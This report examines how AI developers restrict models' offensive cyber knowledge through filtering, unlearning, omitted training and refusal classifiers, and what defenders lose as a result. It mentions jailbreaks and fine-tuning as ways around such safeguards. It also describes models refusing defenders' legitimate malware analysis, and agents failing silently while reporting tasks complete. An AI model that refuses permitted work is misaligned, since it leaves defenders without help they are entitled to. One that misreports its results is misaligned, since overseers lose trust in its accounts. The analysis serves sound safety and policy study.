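# Threat intelligence and security tools as substitutes for AI models without offensive cyber knowledge

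## How a model comes to lack offensive cyber knowledge, and what defenders do

Offensive cyber knowledge is knowledge of how to find and exploit flaws in software, write malware and break into computer systems. Attackers depend on it, and so do many defenders, because much of their work is recognising attacks and working out what they did. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the use of language models in security as inherently dual use. A model that can spot a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use) helps both attackers trying to break in and defenders trying to fix the flaw first.

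Some developers therefore restrict what their general-purpose models know about attacks, or which requests those models answer. A defender who used to ask a model about attacks must instead turn to public catalogues of attacker behaviour, vulnerability databases, machines for testing suspicious files, security companies' reports, or models built for security work. Whether those sources are good enough depends a lot on what the model has lost.

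### Four ways to restrict a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Knowing about web servers and their flaws helps a model predict the next word of a bulletin about a flawed web server, so training stores such facts in the weights. The facts are spread over millions or billions of weights, with no single entry that anyone could look up and delete. In post-training, developers train the model on example conversations and tasks until it behaves as an assistant. The finished model can also use information in the user's prompt without any change to its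 weights.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts safeguards by whether they modify the training data, the weights or the outputs. Leaving cyber tasks out of post-training is a fourth way to produce a model that is little help with attacks, whether or not the developer intended it as a safeguard.

To make a filtered model, the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject before pretraining and trains the model on what is left. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of filtering, and it concerns biology. The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. Training documents with fewer than two of those terms passed the filter, and these made up about 92 percent of the total. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version added a classifier, a small program trained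 to sort texts into two classes, which let harmless documents back in during the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, scored low on hazardous biology and showed no loss on unrelated subjects. They also held up well against fine-tuning (further training, here by an adversary who wants to restore the knowledge) on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

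Filtering sometimes has a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the unfiltered model did not know much to begin with.

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model. The developer trains it further to worsen its performance on one subject while preserving the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and an unlearning method that lowered scores on them to chance. In a later paper, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the cyber questions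 fell from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. This technique steers the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch the steering off can still access the knowledge.

Unlearning in the weights is also fragile. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that a short round of fine-tuning mostly reversed it. Filtering lasts longer, though how much longer depends on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in subject. At the largest size, a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict it as well as an unfiltered one. Unlearning on top of the filter raised that to 150,000, and pushing the model away from medical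 text throughout pretraining raised it to roughly 2.1 million. Medical prose may be easier to relearn than answers to exam questions, which O'Brien and colleagues tested. Either way, a filter delays someone who has the weights and suitable text, and security text is not scarce.

The third way is to leave cyber tasks out of post-training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5, according to its *System Card* (2026). The model then lacks practice more than facts, because its pretraining data can still include text about attacks. With an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic went further and "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities during training, but it did not describe the method.

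The fourth way leaves the knowledge in the model but restricts access to it. A refusal occurs when a model, or a program around it, declines a request that the model could have answered. Developers can train the model to refuse, or add a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. Anthropic uses two stages. A detector that needs little compute checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, and whatever it flags goes to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

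Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how little such a block changes the model itself. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, Anthropic called it the "same underlying model" as Mythos, the company's strongest system for hacking tasks, but used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer cybersecurity questions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also releasing the same model under the Mythos name with some of the safeguards removed. OpenAI also uses safeguards, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for what the company rates as High cyber capability.

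### Ignorance and refusal

Defenders need different remedies for filtered and blocked models. A developer can lift a block for customers it has checked, an arrangement known as vetted access, and an attacker can sometimes get around a block with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to evade the safeguards. Neither method provides knowledge that a filtered model never learned, so someone has to supply the missing material, either in the prompt or through further training.

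Filtered models can use missing knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness for anyone releasing weights to the public, but they also point out that a provider could make use of it by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only.

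Much of the case for substitutes rests on this result. If a model that has never seen an attack can reason about it from a pasted description, then a good public description is very useful. But the test was easy. It used questions chosen to be trivial for a layman who had the abstract, so it measured the ability to look things up. An analyst examining a program that nobody has described yet has no description to give the model.

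Pasting threat intelligence into the prompt does not help with a refusal. The blocked model already has the facts, and the added attack detail may give the classifier more to flag.

### What a cyber filter would take out

Around 2023 a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, who posts as ShayBenMoshe, made a concrete proposal on the forum LessWrong. *On excluding dangerous information from training* suggests that developers keep offensive security material out of the training of their most capable models, and lists what should go:

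- all CVEs, that is, the public records of disclosed vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier;
- explanations of whole classes of vulnerability, such as memory overflows;
- descriptions of exploitation techniques, an exploit being code or a sequence of steps that makes use of a vulnerability;
- the protections that operating systems and compilers put in an exploit's way;
- security tools, including IDA (a program for reading compiled code), Metasploit (a collection of ready exploits), fuzzers, which look for bugs by feeding programs random input, and the capabilities of antivirus products.

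Technical details of real incidents appear as a more debatable addition.

The argument for filtering out this information is that it is narrow and self-contained, that most legitimate users never need it, and that those who do, such as penetration testers, can train their own narrow models. But security teams use the listed material too. Administrators use CVE records to decide what to patch, malware analysts routinely work in IDA, and incident responders publish technical details of real incidents so that the next victim can recognise the same intruder. A filter that selects by subject cannot tell a defender's account of an exploit from an attacker's, since the two may share most of their sentences.

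The main objection in the comments was that a model without security knowledge will write insecure code, and people in a hurry will deploy it. ShayBenMoshe replied that safe programming requires some knowledge of common bugs and how to avoid them, which should stay in the training data, at least for models that write code. It does not require exploit techniques or a list of the specific flaws found in the past few years. This reply is persuasive for programmers but does not apply to incident responders, who work with those recent flaws every day and need to know which ones intruders are using this month.

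The material may also be less self-contained than the proposal assumes. *SHRED* (2026) checked the correct answers to the WMDP questions against the text collections that researchers use to represent the knowledge to be forgotten. In biology, 92.9 percent of the answers shared at least one longer keyword with the collection, compared with 46.1 percent in cyber, where many of the matches were coincidental. A model can learn much of what it needs for cyber from manuals, source code and ordinary writing about computers, and a filter broad enough to remove all of that would make the model worse at programming.

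Security text can be separated from other text. *RedSage* (2026) used a classifier built on the same family of small models that O'Brien and colleagues used to collect cybersecurity documents from a web corpus. The aim was to train a model on those documents, whereas a filter would remove them. No one has shown how to separate the documents about attack from those about defence.

### Three jobs and their questions

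A malware analyst works out what a malicious program does, often by reverse engineering, which means working without the source code. In a typical question, the analyst shows a model a function recovered from a compiled file. The function changes every byte of a block of data with a shifting key, and the analyst asks what it is decoding and where the key comes from.

An incident responder investigates an intrusion, contains it and gets the organisation running again. The responder might provide logs showing that a service account created a scheduled task at three in the morning and then read the memory where Windows keeps passwords. They would ask what the intruder has probably done since and which machines the team should look at first.

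A penetration tester has a client's permission to attack its systems and find out what a real attacker could do. The tester has found a server running software with a known CVE and asks for working code that proves the flaw can be exploited on that server.

Safety classifiers treat the three very differently. Anthropic sorted cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It classed penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it expected to block until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. It classed log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. Some harmless requests are still blocked because the classifier rejects anything that does not look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and set it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.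 In principle, the penetration tester would lose most of the model's help, while the other two would occasionally have a harmless request blocked. A filter like the one in the forum proposal would limit the help all three get.

Deciding what to allow based on the request is also difficult, because a request seldom shows who is asking. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, points out in *Navigating Dual-Use* that a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a common memory bug, may come from a researcher or a state-backed intruder. It recommends options between allowing and refusing, such as allowing a request while monitoring the user, or allowing it after an identity check.

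### What defenders can turn to

Five kinds of source could stand in for the missing help. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour seen in real intrusions. Each entry, called a technique, describes one way of reaching an attacker's goal, such as stealing stored passwords. Vulnerability databases collect CVE records, to which analysts add severity scores, weakness types and lists of affected products. A sandbox runs a suspicious file on an isolated machine and records what the file does. Threat reports from security vendors, such as Mandiant's M-Trends, describe recent attacks that the vendor has worked on. They often list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file hashes or domains that point to a known attack. Specialist security models, such as RedSage, are language models trained further on security text or tasks.

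AI developers use some of the same material. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that they consult ATT&CK and M-Trends to work out how an attacker might misuse a model.

### No public test of a cyber-filtered model

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test in which a general model was pretrained without offensive cyber text and given to malware analysts and incident responders to see what they miss. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

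Roland and colleagues came closest. They trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and research papers, and treated about 40 million tokens of cybersecurity papers as a separate subject that they could include or leave out. They scored each filtered model by the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to predict a given kind of text equally well. The filtered models scored 0.99 on general text, so leaving out the special subjects barely affected performance elsewhere. In a further series of models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the deficit on the excluded subjects grew with model size. The results depended heavily on labelling. When half the training data had no subject label, filtered models still scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. This is discouraging for offensive security, because the field's blurred boundaries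 make its text hard to label.

This work did not involve log files or malware. The excluded texts were academic papers, whereas a real filter would target CVE records and exploit write-ups. The only score measured text prediction, which Roland and colleagues say may not give a complete picture. Most of the evidence on what defenders lose therefore comes from models that had no special training on cyber tasks and models that refuse requests.

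## Four views of whether defenders can manage without it

Without a direct test, people argue from their experience of cleaning up after breaches, training models, or having a model refuse their requests. Their answers fall into roughly four groups, but they are not always answering the same question. Some writers are thinking of models that refuse requests, and others of models that never learned the material. People who work for the same employer can also hold different views. Cisco, the American network equipment company, has staff in three of the four groups.

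### Existing records and tools are enough

Security teams traced intrusions and analyzed malware long before language models existed, and some people think they can keep working without them. These people are mostly disputing the claim that companies need advanced AI to protect themselves, but their argument also applies fairly well to filtered models.

In Cisco's *Why the Fundamentals You Ignored Are the Only Things That Will Save You*, an incident responder who spent years visiting organisations just after a breach writes that attackers' methods changed, but the reason organisations got hurt was "almost always the same". They lacked the basics, such as adequate staffing and logging. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports a similar opinion from security experts, who expect AI mainly to make existing problems worse and think many companies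 can defend themselves adequately by putting more effort into the basics. If they are right, a breached company usually lacked a patch, or a log that would have shown the intruder, rather than knowledge of attacks, so a model that knew more about attacks would not have supplied what was missing.

The malware researcher Marcus Hutchins argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that most attackers have not adopted generative AI, because they stay with whatever is cheap, good enough and easy to maintain. Defenders have usually documented such methods already, which is a reason to expect their existing knowledge to keep working.

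For facts about particular flaws, a database is also a better source than a model's memory. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives a figure of more than 48,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2025, well over a hundred a day. A model's weights contain nothing about flaws that came to light after its training ended. Analysts also revise records after publication, so a model may repeat an outdated severity score. An administrator deciding what to patch therefore has to look the flaw up whichever model they use. On this argument, filtering every CVE out of the training data would make little difference to that administrator.

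Models have also done poorly at reading threat reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o missed at least a tenth of the CVEs named in the reports, and warned that repeated runs could give contradictory answers. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is mostly out of date. But an analyst can still check a record against its source, which is hard to do with something a model learned in training.

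Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC told Axios that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered hacking. Even if public records are free, such a company might not be able to afford staff who know how to use them.

### Professionals can have a separate model

AI developers and some security companies prefer to give the public a restricted model and professionals one that suits their work.

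Irregular gave a rationale for this in 2024. Basic security knowledge, roughly what an undergraduate degree covers, is useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, so having a model withhold it achieves little. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and fewer people need it. Most of those people work for known organisations, which can pass an identity check.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as malware analysis, reverse engineering and checking that a patch works. A smaller group that carries out penetration tests and other authorised attacks can get preview access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained that model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.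 The scheme's advantage is that vetted defenders keep the best general model, while an attacker who sends the same prompt gets a refusal. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying who is using the model and whose systems they are working on.

Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it invited vulnerability researchers and penetration testers to join, in a statement quoted by the technology news site ITPro. Members later had immediate access to a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

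Cisco made a different argument when it launched its Foundation AI team, which builds models for security work. It argued that general-purpose models suit security poorly even without restrictions, because they aren't designed for it and good data on attacks is scarce. Victims often keep incidents to themselves. Many security organisations also have to run models inside their own systems, which rules out externally hosted ones.

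Cisco also rejected retrieval, a cheaper approach in which software searches a document store and pastes relevant passages into a general model's prompt. It judged that retrieval could not provide the precision and consistency that security operations need. Cisco's view contradicts the hope that a model without offensive knowledge could manage with a good database. The team instead trained a small open-weight model, Foundation-Sec-8B, on the records themselves, including CVEs, ATT&CK and threat reports.

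At the launch, Cisco said its forthcoming security model would outperform general models a thousand times larger. Cisco's *AI Models, Right-Sized for Security* (2026), a webinar announcement, makes the narrower, more believable claim that training can help small models with targeted tasks such as finding which part of a program contains a flaw. Cisco does not rely on small models alone. Its *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026) mentions that the company has worked with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, and has access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

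### Defenders need a capable general model that will handle attack material

Under vetted access, the developer still decides what a defender may ask. David Bianco (2026) objects to this in *The safety penalty*. Bianco works for Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, and has spent about thirty years in security, mostly on the defensive side.

His "safety penalty" is the friction that safeguards meant for the general public cause in legitimate security work. For example, a model might decline to deobfuscate malware (undo the scrambling that hides what its code does), so the analyst has to go back to doing it by hand in the middle of an incident. Attackers avoid the penalty because they can pick an open-weight model that does not refuse them.

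Bianco, writing in August 2026, thinks the leading commercial models were worth the friction until a few months earlier, because they reasoned so much better than the alternatives. Since then, he argues, developers have tightened their guardrails and open-weight models have closed most of the gap, so defenders put up with more friction for a smaller advantage.

He proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation has the final say over what its AI is allowed to do. He distinguishes this from data sovereignty, which concerns where data sits and how others treat it. A security team with operational sovereignty has AI at least as capable as its adversaries'. The team either keeps a fallback for when its main model refuses or uses a model that will not refuse.

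In a later Cisco Talos newsletter, Bianco added that he does not oppose guardrails. He wants each organisation to set them in its own software, based on the threats it faces, and to be able to lift one temporarily with authorisation.

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told Forlini (2026) more bluntly, in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His team had switched to an open-weight model after a commercial model's guardrails got in the way of its investigation of a breach. He said that attackers already use agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) without any guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give small companies the same capabilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, so one would expect him to make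 this argument.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals led by researchers at Scale AI, explains that the problem is hard to avoid because a defender asking how a piece of malware survives a restart has to use nearly the same words as someone who wants to write such malware. A model that judges requests by their resemblance to harmful ones will refuse defenders however good their reasons. A person can then rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an automated agent may fail silently and report the task complete. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, and their remedy is milder than Delangue's. They want developers to build models that consider a user's intent and authority, which is compatible with vetted access.

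Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, also takes a position between the two camps. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, she says the problem is that no leading developer offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. This is too strong, because two months before the Hugging Face breach OpenAI had announced a scheme that covers malware analysis. Her criticism does apply to a team that discovers during an incident that it should have enrolled earlier.

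Bianco's proposal would be difficult to put into practice, as he partly concedes. He says that most security teams cannot realistically build and run top-class models themselves, and that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business. Other organisations would need much the same expertise to achieve operational sovereignty.

His argument is about refusals, but it applies to filtered models with little change, because an analyst whose model can't analyze an exploit also ends up working by hand.

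### There is less to replace than it seems

Most of the material for a fourth view comes from Anthropic, though it does not argue that defenders can manage without AI models that have offensive cyber knowledge. It says that Opus 5 improved substantially at cyber tasks without training on them, because the model had become more capable in general. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* similarly attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

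This is plausible given what the work involves. Suppose a program copies an incoming message into a block of memory without checking that the message fits. Anyone who understands how programs use memory can see that a long message will overwrite whatever is stored after the block, even if they have never heard of a buffer overflow. An incident responder needs much the same skill to read a script an intruder left behind. A model that writes good code may therefore work out a lot of what a filter removed. *SHRED* found low keyword overlap for cyber questions, which also suggests this.

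But Opus 5 may still have read about attacks in pretraining, so its progress does not show what a model could do without having read about them.

If general ability brings security skill with it, attackers benefit as well, and a developer who wants to stop them has to block requests, as Anthropic does with Opus 5. Its classifiers let users look for flaws in source code but block penetration testing, exploit generation and scans of compiled programs for flaws. The more closely security skill follows general ability, the more defenders will run into refusals, which is Bianco's complaint.

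### Five points in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact, which the following sections take up with the evidence.

**How much skill is lost?** Most defenders can keep a restricted model if it reads logs and explains scripts about as well as an unrestricted one, but if it does markedly worse, they need the knowledge from somewhere else. The loss may differ from job to job. In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) thinks the lack of cyber training is part of the reason Opus 5 cannot string exploits together as Mythos 5 can. That fits Anthropic's account that the model was good at finding flaws but less good at exploiting them. If the gap is confined to exploitation, it would strengthen the case for giving penetration testers a separate model but matter much less to someone reading logs.

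Hutchins's argument implies that written records cover most of what defenders meet, since attackers reuse what works. One could test this by checking how often the flaw or technique in an intrusion already had a public entry when the defenders came across it. A high share would support those who trust existing records, while a low share would count against them and against specialist models trained on the same records. Cisco itself notes that victims often do not disclose incidents, and neither a catalogue nor a model trained on it can include an attack that nobody reported. Large gaps would favour a general model that can reason about a new attack, provided that the model does not refuse to analyse it.

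Existing tools are enough if analysts, or restricted models, can interpret the output correctly. If interpretation depends on having seen many attacks, defenders need a model with that background. For example, a sandbox might report that a file copied itself to a startup folder, waited ten minutes and then contacted an unfamiliar domain. An experienced analyst recognises a program built to survive a restart and outlast the sandbox's monitoring, while a newcomer sees only a list of events. Interpreting such a log is harder than the test O'Brien and colleagues set their filtered models, because the log seldom contains the answer. Deobfuscation might be an exception, since it is largely a programming puzzle that a good coding model could perhaps solve without having seen malware.

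**Is there time to work without a model?** Shlomo Kramer, a co-founder of the security company Cato Networks, argues in Fortune (2026) that an AI agent can take thousands of actions before a security team notices anything wrong. Bianco argues that defenders need to notice an intruder only once, because the intruder has to evade monitoring at every step, but that they waste this advantage if a model's refusal then stalls the investigation.

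Hutchins replies that fast attacks are nothing new. Language models are slower than ordinary code, and WannaCry, the self-spreading ransomware of 2017, could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. Models can also be slow for defenders. Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and warned that an exceptionally capable model might take half an hour to process a single log.

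The useful test would compare the time from first alarm to containment with and without a model. If the times are close, or if automatic blocks prepared in advance stop the intruder anyway, existing tools are enough. If intruders get much further while analysts work by hand, the team needs a model that will answer immediately. A model available only to vetted users would be enough if the team had enrolled beforehand.

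**Does a separate model keep pace with general ones?** Models offered through vetted access almost automatically do, because OpenAI and Anthropic give professionals the general model, or a close variant of it, with looser restrictions. It is less clear whether a small specialist model can, because its makers have to repeat their training whenever general models improve. If specialist models keep up on real tasks, Cisco's approach works, and a team can own its model outright. If they fall behind, defenders have to either get a developer's approval or run a large open-weight model themselves. Bianco's argument depends on open-weight models having closed most of the gap, so it weakens if they don't keep up as well.

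*Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), announced on 2 December, is an open benchmark from Cisco's Foundation AI team that could help with this. It tests agents that analyse, exploit, defend and repair systems. Because the team also builds specialist models, results from outsiders would be more convincing than its own.

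## How much defensive skill is lost when cyber material is left out

The closest real case is a series of models Anthropic released in 2026. The company tried to lower Claude Opus 4.7's cyber ability during training. It left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July, according to its Opus 5 announcement. A writer for ITPro could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its leading models.

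It is hard to tell how well the attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities worked. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, those capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, but the two models differ in many other ways. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 4.7 without the reduction.

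The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are more informative because Anthropic ran the same tests on Mythos 5, which in July was its strongest model for hacking tasks. Anthropic switched off the safeguards, so the scores reflect the models' abilities, including any that the safeguards would normally block.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic based one test on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continuously feeds unusual input to widely used open-source programs to see what makes them crash. The test uses about 830 entry points, where such input enters a program, from 228 projects. The model gets an entry point in a fully patched program and has to find a flaw, with no hint about where one might be, and start turning it into an attack. Causing a crash through a memory error earns 0.2 points. The score rises as the model gains more control over the program's memory, up to 1.0 for taking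 over which instructions the program runs next.

Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4 percent of targets and Mythos 5 on 80 percent. But Opus 5 got the top score on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

ExploitBench focuses on the later part of the job, turning a flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is, and has to build an exploit with V8's usual protections on. A program verifies the model's progress at 16 checkpoints, from reproducing the crash to running any code the attacker wants. Each model made 410 attempts. In half of them, the software running the test told the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

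In a third test, Anthropic gave the models 50 types of crash in Firefox 147, whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. Each model had to work out which crashes were useful and build an exploit from one of them. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2 percent of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90.0 percent, but it finished far fewer exploits.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
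| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The gap in full exploits is much narrower on ExploitBench than on OSS-Fuzz, possibly because the patch gives the model a head start. Security researchers have also published a lot about attacking V8, and some of it may be in Opus 5's training data.

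The missing training probably explains part of the gap, as TheZvi thinks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about equally capable overall. They scored 160.73 and 159.46 on an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. Since Opus 5 is still much worse at finishing exploits, it presumably lacks something specific. That might be practice, but the gap could also come from something else about the Mythos models.

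Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is easier because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of both models' training. In the eight weeks between them, the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. General improvement therefore seems to add a lot of exploitation skill, even without training on cyber tasks.

Leaving cyber practice out of training may mostly delay a model's skills. According to figures that R&D World collected, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, produced a full exploit in 70.8 percent of Firefox attempts and failed to score on 23.3 percent of OSS-Fuzz targets. By July, Opus 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at finding flaws but still behind on Firefox exploits, at 52.4 percent.

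### Attacks on whole networks

Most intruders get into a network and move through it by exploiting old software, configuration mistakes and stolen passwords, rather than by writing browser exploits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks with weaknesses of this kind. The model started inside each network and had to link several weaknesses to reach a goal, such as stealing data.

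Here Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models:

- On an office network named The Last Ones, it reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- Doing Life is a similar network with antivirus software and some other basic defences. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model had managed, but it completed fewer steps on average.
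- On Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, Opus 5 captured at most 3 of 5 flags. Only Mythos Preview has completed this one, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute judged that all three models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had a way in.

Results on CyScenarioBench, a test that Irregular developed from real incidents, were less favourable. Anthropic ran nine of the test's challenges, and Opus 5 solved 33.7 percent of them on average, against 47.0 percent for Mythos 5. Its simulated networks have monitoring that responds to the attacker and employees of varying alertness, whereas nobody acts on the alarms in the institute's networks. Opus 5 may be good at following a path through a passive network but worse at adapting when defenders respond. With only nine challenges, though, the difference could also come from a few scenarios that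 happened to suit Mythos 5.

### What a defender would notice

These tests all measure attack skills, but defenders use some of the same skills. A programmer looking for flaws in source code would lose almost nothing by using Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5, while a penetration tester who needs a working exploit would lose quite a lot, even with every safeguard off.

For incident responders, the nearest evidence comes from CoBench, an internal Anthropic test unrelated to security. Anthropic gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and staff messages, and the model has to work out why something broke. Opus 5, which had no cyber training, scored slightly better than Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects that the result understates the ability of Mythos 5.1, which tends to run shorter investigations. Still, Opus 5 was at least as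 good as the Mythos models at tracing a fault through logs. Incident responders do much the same work, although someone may have tried to hide the cause from them.

The network tests also give some reason for optimism, because a model that can break into a second machine with a reused password probably understands what that looks like in a log. But an attacker needs only one path that works, and none of these tests measures whether a model can consider every path an intruder might have taken and rule out harmless explanations, as a responder must.

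Defenders can lose more when a classifier blocks their requests than when cyber material is left out of a model's training. When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5, Anthropic's apps pass it to Opus 4.8 by default, so the user gets the abilities in the Opus 4.8 column of the table. The same happens with Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that its classifiers flagged the cyber tests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A penetration tester on the public version would be using a model that completed 22 Firefox exploits, while the underlying model completed 245.

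### Whether the policy continued

Anthropic said that it had not optimised Sonnet 5, a smaller model, for cyber and that any skill probably came from general ability, which is much the same explanation it gave for Opus 5. The summary of the Opus 5 system card states that the model had no specific cyber training, but the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5, released in September, does not mention the subject.

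By then the gap had closed. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Mythos 5.1 was already better than Mythos 5 at exploitation, with top OSS-Fuzz scores on 17 targets, but it was no better at finding flaws.

*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6 percent for Opus 5.5, 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0 percent for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored only 33.7 percent in its own system card, so Anthropic presumably changed which challenges it used or how it ran them.

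The scores fit two explanations. If Anthropic still avoided cyber tasks when training Opus 5.5, then general ability made up for the missing practice within about two months, and leaving such tasks out no longer hurts defenders much. If Anthropic had started to include them, the missing practice may have limited Opus 5.

Cheaper models are also catching up at cyber tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers Sonnet 5.5 comparable to Opus 5 at these tasks and therefore sends higher-risk requests to the older Sonnet 5. The company still relies on blocking for its strongest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as again being one model with different safeguards.

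### Missing practice and missing text

None of this shows what a filtered model would be like, because Anthropic left out practice and did not say it had removed documents about security. Its description of Opus 5's training data mentions public web text and some filtering by classification, but does not list security among the filtered subjects. Opus 5 was almost certainly trained on CVE records, textbooks and published exploits.

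Most of the evidence on leaving material out of training comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested what knowledge their filtered models retained, using both multiple-choice questions and a cloze test. In the multiple-choice version, a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options from the wording alone. In the cloze version, it has to complete a statement without seeing any options, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

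This matters for defenders because analysts rarely ask multiple-choice questions. If cyber filtering worked as well, a model would lack the information to identify which malware family leaves a certain file behind.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze version. Filtered models were clearly better at withstanding fine-tuning and held up through 10,000 steps of it.

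The filtered models' success with pasted abstracts is encouraging for pairing such models with a database, but the researchers always supplied the right abstract. A responder looking at an unfamiliar log entry has to find the right record among thousands, and a model trained without material on the attack may not produce useful search terms.

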